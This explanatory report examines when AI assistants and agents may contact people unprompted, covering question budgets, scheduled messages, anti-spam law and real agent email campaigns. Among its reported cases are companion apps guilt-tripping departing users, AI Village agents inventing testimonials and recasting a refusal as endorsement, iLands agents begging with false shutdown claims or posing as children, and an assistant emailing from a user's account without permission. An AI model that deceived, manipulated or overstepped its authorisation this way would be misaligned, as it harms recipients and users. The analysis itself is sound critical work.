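A hard limit on the number of questions spares users more than telling an agent to ask sparingly, but Zhang and colleagues also found that it matters which questions the agent asks. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, which differed in how hard the questions were to read and how worthwhile they were. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the worse questions more tiring 75% of the time. Length made little difference. The fatigue came mainly from questions not worth asking, such as asking a user to confirm which order they meant when they had placed only one.

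Some models used their questions much better than others. In telephone-company support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 and gained 5.5 points over asking none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The models that asked well did best when limited to two or three questions, and the others did best when limited to one.

Remembering earlier answers helps too. In one version, the model checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already told it. This reduced the burden by a further 13%, removing 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful. Without the record, the same kind of check removed good and bad questions alike.

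Limits on contact can also hide cases where an assistant should have contacted its user but didn't. In shopping tasks, even models with no limit discovered only 31% of what the simulated shoppers wanted but had not mentioned. A developer who measured only the quality of the questions asked would have missed this shortfall.

These budgets apply to questions within a task the user has started. Someone who asks an assistant to buy shoes expects it to ask their size. A budget for unprompted contact would have to cover a day or a week, and ideally all of a user's assistants together. It would also need a strict definition of exempt contact. Zhang and colleagues exempted exchanges that the service required, such as identity checks, but a company could easily decide that its own announcements were required too.

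### After the user has finished

People often signal that they are done without saying so directly. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do next. In one example, a user preparing an event installation writes that the paperwork is final and that they will load the car after work tomorrow. An ordinary reply wishes them a safe drive, while a successful one suggests packing the car in reverse order so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

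The test used 198 synthetic conversations, with 191 points at which the user had signalled that the task was complete. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.5, passed at 37.2% of these points, and 14 models passed at fewer than 20%. Failed replies mostly repeated work the model had already delivered or closed with a generic remark. GPT-5.4 was the judge. When the researchers tried judges from other companies, GPT-5.5's lead over the runner-up shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 with one judge and 5.0 with another.

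Harfi and colleagues also asked people to compare replies written with the benchmark's scoring guide against the same model's ordinary replies. Participants preferred the guided reply in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. This shows that people like a specific suggestion better than a bland one, but not that they like it better than silence, which was not an option. The user had also just written to the model and would expect some reply, so the result doesn't support sending the packing tip as a new message the next morning.

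The scoring has another drawback for training assistants. Offers such as "let me know if you need anything" always fail because they add nothing specific, even though they are a kind of availability display that leaves the next move to the user. If developers rewarded only new suggestions, they would teach models to keep talking when people are trying to leave.

Some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, make it harder for users to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A language model played the user. After the app had replied to four messages, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply.

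The manipulative replies fell into six kinds. Some hinted that the user would miss something by leaving. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The users were simulated, so the recordings show what the apps did but not how real people would feel about it.

A goodbye is a clear refusal of further conversation for now. Repeating it is awkward, and the user may feel rude closing the app on a companion that claims to be upset. If the user stays for ten more messages after such a reply, that is weak evidence that they wanted to keep talking. An app maker who measures success by conversation length would still count those messages as an improvement.

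The packing tip and the guilt trip both extend the conversation after the user has said they are leaving, but the tip needs no answer. The user can read it, close the app and pack the car. A reply that works only if the user answers it, like the guilt trip, takes more of their time.

### Contact planned for later

An assistant that may write later also has to avoid sending messages that no longer make sense. *Proactive AI* (Yang, October 2026) describes a design for this. Suppose a user mentions an interview tomorrow, and the assistant plans to wish them luck in the morning. If the user then says the employer has cancelled the interview, an ordinary timer would still send the message.

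Yang's system keeps a queue of two kinds of planned contact. A "Send" entry contains a prepared message for the near future. A "Reconsider" entry contains only a time at which the system will decide whether to say anything. When either falls due, a language model reviews it together with everything the user has said since, then confirms, changes or cancels it. If the user writes while the model is still deciding, the system discards the decision and starts again.

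The language model proposes messages, but ordinary software with fixed rules controls the clock and decides whether a message may go out. Messages sent without new input from the user must respect four controls:

- Authorisation: the user has permitted this kind of contact.
- Quiet hours: no unprompted messages arrive at the times set aside.
- Rate limits: there is a cap on how often the system may write.
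- Revocable plans: the user can inspect the queue and cancel anything in it.

A visible queue is better than a single notification switch because the user can refuse a message before it arrives and cancel one reminder without losing the rest. But few people are likely to open a list of messages they have not yet received. Asking when the plan is made ("Shall I check in after the interview?") would catch more mistakes. The paper requires the controls but leaves their settings to whoever runs the system. It presents a working prototype and an illustrative dialogue, but no trial with users.

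One optional feature works against these controls. The user can turn on a limit to the system's silence, after which it has to make contact. The rule requires a message when all of these are true:

feature switched on + deadline set + deadline passed + contact currently permitted

The deadline restarts after each message the system sends, whether or not the user replies. With a three-day deadline and no rate limit, a user who never replied would receive about ten messages a month, even though repeated silence is evidence that they don't want them. It would be better to restart the deadline only after the user replies.

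Quiet hours cause a smaller problem. If the deadline passes during them, the system must try again as soon as contact is allowed, so a user whose quiet hours end at seven could get a chatty message at exactly seven. Designers should treat the end of quiet hours as the earliest permitted time and still look for a suitable moment after it.

Quiet hours also need exceptions that the user chooses in advance. When the traveller's assistant agrees that afternoon to watch the flight, it could ask whether to sound an alert overnight if the airline cancels and the traveller needs to rebook before morning. The question takes a few seconds and saves the assistant from having to make a difficult guess at 11.20 at night.

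In Yang's example, the user asks for space, the system stays silent that evening, and two days later it checks in unprompted. The user did not say that the request would expire after two days, so the system turned an open-ended refusal into a short pause by picking the date itself, though a friend might well do the same. It would be safer to wait for the user to return, unless they had asked it to check in.

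### Products that message first

Consumer products have used different kinds of permission. In 2025, news outlets reported that Meta let some of its chatbots send a follow-up only if the user had recently sent several messages, and a second one only if the user replied. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced the same year, prepared daily updates based on the user's past chats and any apps the user had connected, such as a calendar. Either product may have changed since.

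Meta's reported rule treats past conversation as implicit consent to one more message. Several recent messages are decent evidence that someone enjoys talking to a chatbot when they choose to, but weaker evidence that they want it to write to them, just as a regular customer may not want the shop to telephone. The second half of the rule is more considerate, since it treats one unanswered message as a reason to stop. It would still need to take account of what a reply said, because a user may reply to ask the chatbot to leave them alone.

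Pulse relied on a more general permission. People who turned it on had agreed to daily updates, but not necessarily to every topic. A single daily batch is easier to expect and ignore than messages at odd times. Still, someone who once asked about a frightening symptom may not want to see it in a daily summary, so the assistant still has to judge which old conversations to bring up.

It also matters who gains from the message. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can profit when a follow-up brings someone back to its apps, even if they would rather have stayed away. A subscription company has less to gain from each extra minute of use, but it may worry that customers who stop opening the app will cancel. A message can still be welcome when the company has one of these incentives, but the company would be unwise to treat a rise in visits as proof of consent, because a guilt-inducing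 goodbye could also raise visits.

One way to limit the effect of that incentive is for the assistant to contact the user only for reasons that would still hold if they never returned to the app. News of a cancelled flight meets this test because the traveller can rebook directly with the airline. A reminder the user requested also meets it. "I was thinking about our chat yesterday" rarely would, unless the user had asked for that kind of company. A lonely user might well ask for it, and the assistant should then write as often as they chose and make the messages as easy to stop as to start.

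## When does a published address permit a message?

A published address permits a message when the person made it public to receive messages of that kind. Canadian law comes close to this principle for commercial messages. It requires that the recipient published the address or had someone publish it, that no refusal of such messages appears alongside it, and that the message is relevant to the recipient's work. Other countries have stricter or looser rules. These laws usually don't cover a thank-you note or a research question, so whether the address permits one depends on custom.

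### Canada's test, clause by clause

The statute is Justice Canada's *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (2010), which most people call Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation, or CASL. It took effect in July 2014. Section 6 bans commercial emails, texts and similar messages unless the recipient has given express or implied consent. Section 10(9) recognises implied consent in only four situations:

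- Relationship: the recipient has an existing relationship with whoever sends the message, causes it to go out or permits it.
- Publication: the recipient has "conspicuously published" the address or had someone publish it, no statement beside it refuses unsolicited commercial messages, and the message is relevant to the recipient's work.
- Disclosure: the recipient gave the sender the address directly, for example on a business card, without refusing such messages, and the message is relevant to their work.
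- Regulations: the government has added the situation by regulation.

Relationships count only for a limited time.

| What the recipient did | How long consent lasts |
|---|---|
| Bought, leased or bartered for something, or accepted an investment opportunity | Two years |
| Signed another written contract with the sender | Until two years after it expires |
| Made an inquiry or application about such a deal | Six months |
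| Gave money or time to a charity, party or candidate, or attended its meeting | Two years |
| Belonged to a club or voluntary association | Until two years after membership ends |

These limits are arbitrary, since nobody becomes less willing to hear from a shop exactly two years after buying a kettle. But an agent can check a date much more reliably than it can judge someone's mood. More surprisingly, the relationship clause has no relevance requirement, so the shop could spend those two years advertising garden furniture to the person who bought the kettle.

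Under section 13 of Canada's anti-spam law, anyone who claims to have consent must prove it. *From Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) Guidance on Implied Consent*, published by the CRTC, the telecommunications regulator that enforces the law, suggests saving a screenshot of the page or recording its web address and the date. A sender who buys a list of addresses must still prove consent. An AI agent could keep such records for every message with almost no effort, so it has less excuse for not having them than a busy salesperson does.

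A user probably can't escape responsibility by blaming the agent, because section 6 also covers people who cause or permit a message to be sent. The law applies even if the agent runs abroad, as long as someone uses a computer in Canada to send or open the message.

### Blackstone's 385,668 emails

In the summer of 2014, Blackstone Learning Corp. sent 385,668 emails to employees of 25 federal and provincial government organisations in Canada. It was selling courses in subjects such as grammar, technical writing and stress management. Blackstone argued that it had implied consent because the addresses were publicly available. As support, it produced an email in which a Department of Industry official had only copied out section 10(9) and underlined parts of it.

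The CRTC (2016) decided that the law sets a "higher standard than the simple public availability" of an address. An employer that lists an employee's address on its website can create implied consent to messages about that employee's role, but a third party that copies the address on its own initiative, or sells it in a list, cannot.

Blackstone lost mainly for lack of evidence. It did not show where it found any of the addresses, whether a refusal appeared beside them, or why the courses were relevant to the recipients. Stobbe (2016), in *Dear CASL*, notes that such courses were arguably relevant to many government employees, so a company with better records might have been able to defend some of the messages.

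The CRTC received at least 60 complaints, roughly one for every 6,400 emails, and some people bought courses during the campaigns. An agent that monitored only complaints and sales would have judged the campaigns a success. But the CRTC concluded that the emails had annoyed a large number of people, most of whom presumably deleted them without complaining.

It reduced the penalty from 640,000 to 50,000 Canadian dollars, partly because the campaigns had lasted only about two months. The reduced penalty was about 13 cents an email, which a company selling courses might consider a reasonable price for advertising.

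### Why a job title is not enough

CompuFinder, another training company, had kept better records. It gave the regulator a table of addresses, with links to the pages where they appeared and the recipients' job titles where it knew them. The CRTC (2017) considered 317 of its emails. CompuFinder relied on published addresses for 132 of them, and the regulator did not find a single one that met all the conditions. The failures included:

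- An employee of a cable company, whose address came from a directory that had apparently copied it from another website.
- The operator of a martial arts school, whose address was in a directory that accepted entries from users but whose terms of use prohibited unsolicited commercial messages.
- A professor at an Ontario university, whose name was on a list of retired professors that did not mention any remaining duties.
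- General addresses beginning with "info@", for which CompuFinder did not explain what the courses had to do with the business.

An agent that read only the martial arts school's entry would have missed the refusal, so agents need to check a site's terms as well as the text around the address.

CompuFinder also argued that it had been emailing some organisations for so long that its emails had become relevant to them. The CRTC rejected this because the company had no evidence that anyone had replied to the emails or welcomed them. If an agent finds that its user has already emailed someone a dozen times, it should check that the person replied before it treats those emails as evidence of a relationship.

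In 2020, the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed CompuFinder's appeals. It held that a job title is "plainly not the same" as a person's functions or duties. CompuFinder had supplied only titles, which left the regulator and the court to guess what each person did and how a course related to it. The court did not rule out that a title could be clear enough by itself, but it advised senders who rely on a published address to be ready to state what the recipient does and explain why the message is relevant to that work. The Supreme Court of Canada (2021) declined to hear a further appeal.

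In an example from the regulator's guidance, a marketing officer's published address permits an email about a course on social media marketing, but a chief operating officer's does not permit one about how to be an administrative assistant.

The court's advice helps AI agents, but a language model can write a plausible explanation of why almost any product matters to almost any job. It could say, for example, that a retired professor might "benefit from improved time management". The explanation is useful only if it refers to duties that the page describes and the agent recorded it before sending the message.

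Even a clear legal test may have little effect if senders don't expect anyone to enforce it. Companies face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars per violation, but the enforcement measures the CRTC (2026) lists for the six months to March 2026 are 11 warning or information letters, 96 demands for documents and two orders to preserve data.

### Australia, Europe and the United States

Other countries give a published address more weight than Canada does, or less.

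| Place | May a business send marketing to a stranger's published address? | What about existing customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, if the recipient published it, did not refuse and does relevant work | Yes, for two years after a purchase |
| Australia | Not on the strength of publication alone | Yes, if the relationship is continuing and the marketing relates to it |
| EU | Not to individuals without prior consent; national rules vary for companies | Yes, for similar products, with a chance to refuse |
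| UK | Not to individuals without prior consent, but companies' addresses are open | Yes, for similar products, with a chance to refuse |
| United States | Yes, until the recipient opts out | Yes, until the recipient opts out |

*Avoid sending spam*, from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), uses a bank as an example of inferred consent. The bank may tell someone with a savings account about another account that pays more interest, but may not try to sell them insurance. A single purchase does not establish inferred consent either, although in Canada it would permit two years of marketing. The Australian approach is closer to what customers are likely to expect, but it is harder to automate because the agent has to judge whether a relationship is continuing and what it covers.

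ACMA's *Statement of Expectations* also tells businesses not to send messages inviting people back after they unsubscribe. It rejects refer-a-friend schemes because only the person who will receive the messages can consent to them. Canada is more lenient and exempts the first message after a referral if it meets certain conditions, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Industry Canada publishes final version of CASL regulations*.

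A business that is unsure whether it has consent can't simply email to ask. In Australia and Canada, an electronic message that asks for consent to marketing already counts as marketing, so the sender must already have some form of consent. Without this rule, spammers could send unsolicited emails asking for permission.

The EU's 2002 directive on electronic privacy makes an exception for existing customers. A business that obtained someone's email address during a sale may advertise its own similar products if it offered an easy way to refuse when it collected the address and repeats the offer in every message. The UK has kept this rule and extends it to negotiations for a sale, so asking for a quote can be enough. A 2025 Act created a similar exception for charities. British companies have much less protection than individuals from unsolicited email, though an employee whose name is in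 the address can still object under data protection law.

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 does not require consent for marketing email. According to National Law Review, each email must instead have an honest subject line, a label identifying it as an advertisement, the sender's physical address and a way to opt out. The sender must also honour opt-outs promptly. Opt-outs suit a recipient who hears from a few businesses but, like a rate limit on each sender, they do not stop everyone else from writing once.

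### Phone calls with AI voices

In the United States, a published phone number permits much less if the caller is a machine. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a caller who uses one to ring a mobile phone needs the person's prior express consent, except in an emergency. This applies whatever the call is about, so an agent that may freely email an engineer a question about a bridge would need permission to call the engineer's mobile and ask it aloud. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, though they may still agree with it.

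Australia treats commercial calls with AI voices as telemarketing. A business needs consent to call a number on the national Do Not Call Register. The register holds more than half of the country's active numbers but excludes those used mainly for business. Canada's telemarketing rules were under review in 2026. According to emailexpert, one question was whether to align the rules' definition of telemarketing with the anti-spam law's definition of a commercial message.

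The stricter American rule for voices makes sense, because a ringing phone is harder to ignore than an email.

### What the laws leave out

Anti-spam laws mainly protect people from marketing. If an agent thanks a librarian, asks an engineer about a bridge or invites a novelist to talk about their work, Canada's anti-spam law (CASL) does not apply as long as the message has no commercial purpose. CASL also exempts inquiries to a business about what it does, so an agent may ask a plumber for a price.

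But a message can become commercial by accident. Under CASL, a message is commercial if even one of its purposes is to encourage a purchase, and its links and contact details count as evidence of that purpose. ACMA likewise warns that a link to a web page with commercial content is likely to make the message commercial. A sincere thank-you note that ends with "Written by my AI assistant. Try it free!" could therefore be an advertisement in both Canada and Australia. Developers should leave such slogans out of personal messages sent by their agents.

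Outside these laws, professional customs give a better idea of what a published address is for, though they differ between professions.

Academics publish their addresses partly so that students and other researchers can contact them. A short question about a particular paper is normal, and some professors explain on their websites what a prospective student should send. Their usual complaint is about messages that praise "your esteemed research" and have plainly gone to a whole department. An agent should read the paper before writing, and shouldn't request an hour-long conversation about something the abstract already explains.

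Journalists want tips, corrections and stories in the area they cover. An address at the end of an article about railways is a reasonable place to send information about a railway, but not a press release about an unrelated product. This standard is much like Canada's relevance test, but it also covers non-commercial messages.

Open-source maintainers often have a public email address because it appears automatically beside each change they make to the code, so its presence there is weak evidence that they want email. *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, a long-standing guide by Eric Raymond and Rick Moen, advises people to send questions about a project to its mailing list instead of to individual developers. Others can then answer, and the next person with the same problem can find the answer. Security flaws are an exception. Posting one in public could help attackers, so many projects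 give a private address for reporting them.

In each profession, a person can override the custom by saying what they prefer. If a professor's website says "No unsolicited requests, please," an agent should not send a research question, although the notice has no effect under CASL if the question isn't commercial. The custom covers only the first message.

### What a reply from a professor shows

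Academics often answer strangers. Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2012), in *Temporal Distance and Discrimination*, emailed 6,548 professors at US universities in the names of fictional students considering a doctorate. Each email asked for a ten-minute meeting, either that day or a week later. About two-thirds of the professors replied.

The two-thirds who replied may not all have welcomed the email. Answering prospective students is part of a professor's job, and a reply could be a refusal or a suggestion to contact somebody else. Nobody asked the professors whether they would have preferred not to receive the message.

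Replies also depended on who seemed to be writing. When the meeting was a week away, professors agreed to see white men 26% more often than women and students from ethnic minorities. White men also got more replies, and faster. For same-day meetings, the differences nearly disappeared. The emails were otherwise identical, so the differences can't have come from how relevant or burdensome the request was. A developer who rewarded an agent for replies would teach it that a message is more welcome when a white man sends it.

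The content of a reply is better evidence of interest. Someone who writes "Happy to talk, and have you seen the 1962 drawings?" shows interest by offering something the sender didn't request, while "Please see my website" shows only that the person received the message.

### Testing one email

Suppose that Marta runs a company in Halifax, Nova Scotia, that inspects bridges with drones. She tells her agent to find new customers. It picks Daniel, who works for a nearby town, and drafts an email offering a free demonstration. Under the Canadian test, the agent should check the following before sending it:

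1. Is the message commercial? Yes. The demonstration is free, but its purpose is to sell inspections.
2. Does Canadian law apply? Yes, because Marta's agent sends the email from a computer in Canada.
3. Do they have an existing relationship? Daniel asked Marta for a quote eight months ago and bought nothing. Consent based on an inquiry lasts six months, so it has expired.
4. Did Daniel publish the address, or have someone publish it? The agent first found it on a list that a data broker had compiled, which doesn't count. But it is also on the town's own website, which probably does, since the town is his employer.
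5. Does the site refuse such messages? The agent reads the contact page and the terms of use, and finds no refusal.
6. Is the message relevant to his work? His title, "coordinator", proves nothing. The page adds that he arranges inspections of the town's bridges, which are what Marta sells.
7. Does the email contain what the law requires? It must identify Marta's company, give contact details and include a working way to unsubscribe. If Daniel uses it, the company has ten business days to stop.
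8. Can Marta prove all this? The agent saves a dated copy of the page and a sentence explaining how her service relates to Daniel's duties.

The email probably passes. It would fail at step 6 if Marta sold stress-management courses and the agent knew only Daniel's job. It would also fail if the agent sent it to the retired engineer on the history society's website, who no longer has inspections to arrange. Step 1 would show that the law doesn't cover a question to the engineer about how the bridge was built.

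If Daniel didn't answer, Canadian law would let Marta's agent keep writing until he unsubscribed or the town changed its website, because section 10(9) does not limit how many messages a published address permits. The agent would need its own rule to stop after the first message.

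## What happened when AI agents wrote to strangers?

AI agents that wrote to strangers in 2025 and 2026 annoyed many of them and pleased a few. The agents usually had a reason for choosing each person, such as a relevant job or a famous piece of work, but they treated that reason as a sign that the person wanted to hear from them. Most of the evidence comes from the agents' operators and from recipients who felt strongly enough to publish something, so it largely leaves out people who deleted or enjoyed an email without writing about it.

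### The AI Village

Sage, a non-profit, runs the AI Village, a long experiment in which AI models with their own computers and internet access pursue goals the organisers set. In late 2025, one goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude models in the Village emailed charities about it. For another goal, they promoted a daily puzzle game to games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers' own account, counts about 300 attempted emails in two weeks. Only a few dozen reached anybody, because the models had invented most of the addresses.

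Two people at Heifer International, the one charity that answered, wrote back separately, and both declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other models that this counted as "social proof". Over the next few dozen emails, the models described the refusal as praise, then claimed that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Opus 4.1 repeated that claim even though it had correctly understood the rejection it received.

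The agents' first mistake was to infer interest from expertise. A charity that fights poverty may want to know about a good benefits tool without wanting to assess every tool a stranger has built. Their second mistake, which was much worse, was to treat a polite refusal as an endorsement, which put Heifer's name into pitches to other charities, including GiveDirectly. People have good reason never to reply if they expect a polite refusal to be used as a testimonial.

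The false claims would also have undermined any consent the emails obtained. The journalists received false claims too. Sonnet 4.5 told one video channel that it had followed the channel "for years", and other models made up testimonials from teachers. Tekofsky noticed that most of the Claude models' emails about the game started out accurate but drifted from the facts after five to ten messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its emails truthful, but this might be due either to the model or to the small number of emails it wrote, which was only seven.

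### A thank-you on Christmas Day

On 25 December 2025, the organisers told the agents to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to thank famous programmers, first Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, then Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. The email to Pike praised his career at length, especially his taste for simplicity.

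Pike published the thank-you message with a reply saying he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the money and natural resources that companies spend on AI, and to being thanked for simpler software by a product of that spending.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the Village's records. In the log entries he published, the agent confirmed Pike's address and the subject line, then checked that the count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. It never considered in those entries whether Pike would like the email. It marked the act of kindness as complete as soon as the message was sent.

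The agent treated public work and a kind motive as an invitation. Pike released software for people to use, which might invite a bug report but is weak evidence that he wants fan mail from a machine. A kind motive is even weaker evidence, because it describes the sender and not the recipient. The benefit was doubtful too. Willison argues that thank-you notes from AI can't feel meaningful. If most recipients agree, even a welcome note does little good, so the agent would have to be almost certain that the recipient would welcome it before sending one. Pike's anger doesn't show how the other programmers felt, though, and some people may enjoy such a note.

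GPT-5.2, another agent in the Village, handled one detail better by putting "no reply needed" in the subject line of its thank-you email to the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research skills. That spared the staff from feeling they owed an answer, though they still had an email to deal with.

### Should a person approve every message?

Willison thought the organisers had missed the point when they wrote about the errors in the earlier emails. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was sending unsolicited email to real people "without any human review". He wanted humans to keep deciding whether to take up a stranger's time.

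Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not yet dealt with the question. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, which Binksmith conceded they should probably have done when the agents began writing to charities. The agents had email accounts so the team could see how they handled real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Binksmith also defended watching how agents pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important", according to Hawking in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

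The observations may well be valuable, but the people who received the emails had not agreed to take part. Binksmith also expected the emails to have wasted very little time. That is probably true of a few dozen short messages, but Pike's complaint was not about time.

Human review would have caught the invented testimonials. It would do less to prevent emails like the one to Pike, because people are also poor judges of whether a stranger wants contact, and a reviewer might have approved that one. Review also makes someone responsible for each message, and it limits how many are sent because reading 300 drafts is tedious.

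The new instruction is too broad if taken literally. It would stop an agent organising an event from asking a venue whether a room was free, although venues publish their addresses to get such questions. Willison first wondered why the organisers didn't take away the agents' email accounts, then decided that the organisers needed the instruction anyway, because an agent with free use of a computer can find other ways to send a message.

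### Letters to researchers

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender asked about his recent paper on whether AI models could detect their own lack of consciousness. In the second paragraph, the sender identified itself as Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent. It said the paper addressed questions it actually faced.

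Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Shevlin was taken aback by the agent's email, found it quite sophisticated and replied. The agent's operator, a Stanford student named Alexander Yue, came forward most of a month later. Yue had given the agent a memory, web access and a limited budget, and told it to decide for itself what to do. The agent also wrote to researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who didn't answer. Shevlin and Yue both warned against treating the email as evidence that the agent was conscious.

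The agent guessed that someone who publishes on AI consciousness would like to hear from an AI. It was right about Shevlin, but the other two researchers didn't reply, which is weak evidence either way. The agent was unable to read Shevlin's thoughtful reply, perhaps because of an error. An agent that can't read replies can't see a refusal either, so its operator should test that it can read them before it writes to anyone.

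Shevlin then posted about the exchange, and more agents emailed him with follow-up questions. They had treated his interest in one email as a general invitation. The first email presumably appealed to him partly because it was so unusual, which the later ones could not be. Shevlin told Fast Company that he expects everyone to get highly personalised emails from bots, and that he might need an agent of his own to filter them.

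In September, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted two emails from AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), calling them "vaguely coherent". One agent described how websites' defences against bots had treated it and offered its findings for free. The other had surveyed sign-up forms that contain traps for AI systems. It said it had not applied to join any of the sites, because the traps were meant to catch AI systems answering as if they were people.

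That agent respected a refusal aimed at machines, but it treated the lack of one from Schneier as permission. Schneier supposed that the models had learned from their training data that he was someone to write to with random security problems, and noted that many humans behave as if they had learned the same thing. Agents could concentrate these emails on fewer people, because thousands of agents may run on the same few models, which are likely to suggest the same few experts. One of Schneier's readers jokingly proposed a fairly practical way to refuse, which was to spread the word online, before the next training run, that he doesn't respond to emails from AI agents.

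### What disclosure settles

All these senders identified themselves as AI. The email to Pike named a model as its sender and ended with a notice about AI. One of the two that wrote to Schneier said it was an AI in its first sentence, and the other said so near the end.

Disclosure matters most if the recipient writes back, because they know, as Shevlin did, that they are answering a machine. Disclosure may also make an email easier to ignore.

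Disclosing that the sender is an AI doesn't establish permission for the first message, since the recipient sees the disclosure only when the message arrives. Pike knew that an AI had written to him, and that was much of what angered him. Disclosure in the subject line would at least let people delete the email without opening it.

Naming the model also doesn't tell the recipient who is responsible. Willison saw comments from people who were outraged at Anthropic because Pike's email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic had nothing to do with the experiment. Anyone who wants the emails to stop needs to know who operates the agent and how to contact that person or group. The notice on Pike's email warned that the Village published all conversations with the agent by default, so even a request to be left alone could have ended up online.

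One of Schneier's agents complained that websites blocked it the same way whether or not it admitted to being a bot, so "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". The agent had an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument is sound. If honest agents get no better treatment than dishonest ones, operators will be tempted to stop labeling their agents as AI. Email services could make the label useful to recipients by sorting declared AI messages into a separate folder, but if few people opened it, operators would have the same reason to hide that their messages came from AI.

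### iLands

iLands is a platform on which people create AI agents with names, personalities and memories, and the agents try to earn money online. In September 2026, its agents sent large numbers of emails to journalists, lawyers and academics.

Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, estimated that he had received about 40 emails from AI agents in a week (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some only asked questions, but most requested a donation or offered to work for pay.

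The freelance writer Ernie Smith (2026) shared a post in which the founder, Kaixin Tang, explains why the agents wanted money. Agents pay for their computing with "tokens", which cost about $1 per 1,000. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends an average of about 230 a day, so its starting balance lasts between two and six weeks. A $20 sale, if all of it went on tokens, would keep an average agent running for another 87 days. An agent that sends an unwanted email pays only for the computing needed to write it, however much the email annoys the recipient.

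The agents used this need for money in their appeals. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a newsroom that received repeated emails from agents begging for $20 and claiming that they would otherwise be shut down. Some agents pretended to be children. Yet Tang's post describes running out of tokens as a "recoverable state", which 173 of more than 27,000 agents had entered. An email can therefore be honest about coming from an AI and still mislead the reader about what will happen to the agent without the money. Such an email exploits people's kindness, as the mall robot did when it acted troubled.

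A highly relevant message can still be unwelcome. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Ernie Smith, who writes about internet history, describes an agent that pointed out a myth on his website about the origin of the "404" error code, then offered to do similar research for him. He received over a dozen such pitches in three days, typically asking about $25. The agents had matched their services to his interests, but they were pitching to a competitor who does that research for a living and needed the work himself.

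Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, reports that an agent called Valdris asked to advertise a short Dungeons & Dragons adventure in a games outlet's announcement section. The pitch had a better claim to be welcome than some, since a human designer might reasonably have asked the same. But iLands agents had been flooding journalists' inboxes, which gave all of them a bad reputation, and Codega dismissed the pitch as trash.

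### "No platform directive"

Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Tang accepted that the burden on recipients was just as real.

The statement may be accurate, but it is a weak defence. Nobody needs to order an agent to write to strangers if it has to support itself, can send email and loses nothing when people dislike its messages. iLands chose those conditions. If nobody ordered the emails, then no person had considered whether Sebo wanted them. Willison made the same complaint about the Village.

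The company added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that people could use it to unsubscribe from an individual email or from everything iLands sent.

Unsubscribing from every agent matters more, because someone who opts out of one can still hear from tens of thousands of others. Tang was also reviewing rate limits, controls for stopping contact and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably keep several agents from writing to the same person and would probably have helped Sebo most.

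By 23 October, iLands counted 77,508 active agents, nearly three times the figure in Tang's September post, though the two counts may use different definitions.

### The recipients who were glad

Some good came of these emails. Shevlin enjoyed the February letter enough to answer it. iLands reports that one of its agents, Pip, wrote to him looking for work, that he later replied, and that the exchange led to a paid commission. Another agent wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared its letter publicly. A rule against all unsolicited email from agents would have prevented these exchanges.

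These successes are hard to weigh because the company picked them to promote itself and doesn't compare them with the number of emails its agents sent. Sharing a letter also doesn't necessarily mean the recipient liked it, since Pike shared his too. The examples do show that a person's field is a poor guide to their wishes. Shevlin and Sebo both work on AI consciousness, yet one commissioned an agent and the other received an apology.

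Even the agent that annoyed Ernie Smith had something useful to tell him, because most writers would want to know about a myth on their website. He might have welcomed a two-line correction with no sales pitch.

Agents can also look for work without writing to anyone. iLands features a songwriting agent called Rob that chose "an open door over cold outreach". Rob has a public page, offers the first verse free and takes payment only once both sides have agreed. The page displays Rob's availability, though it may bring in fewer customers than cold emails would. Researchers who enjoy letters from agents could also say so on their websites.

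### When the user had not agreed

Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, made a different mistake in August 2026. Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded Moxxie Ventures, reported that it had sent an innocuous email from her account without asking her. According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page, she lost trust in the assistant and disconnected her email. The company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

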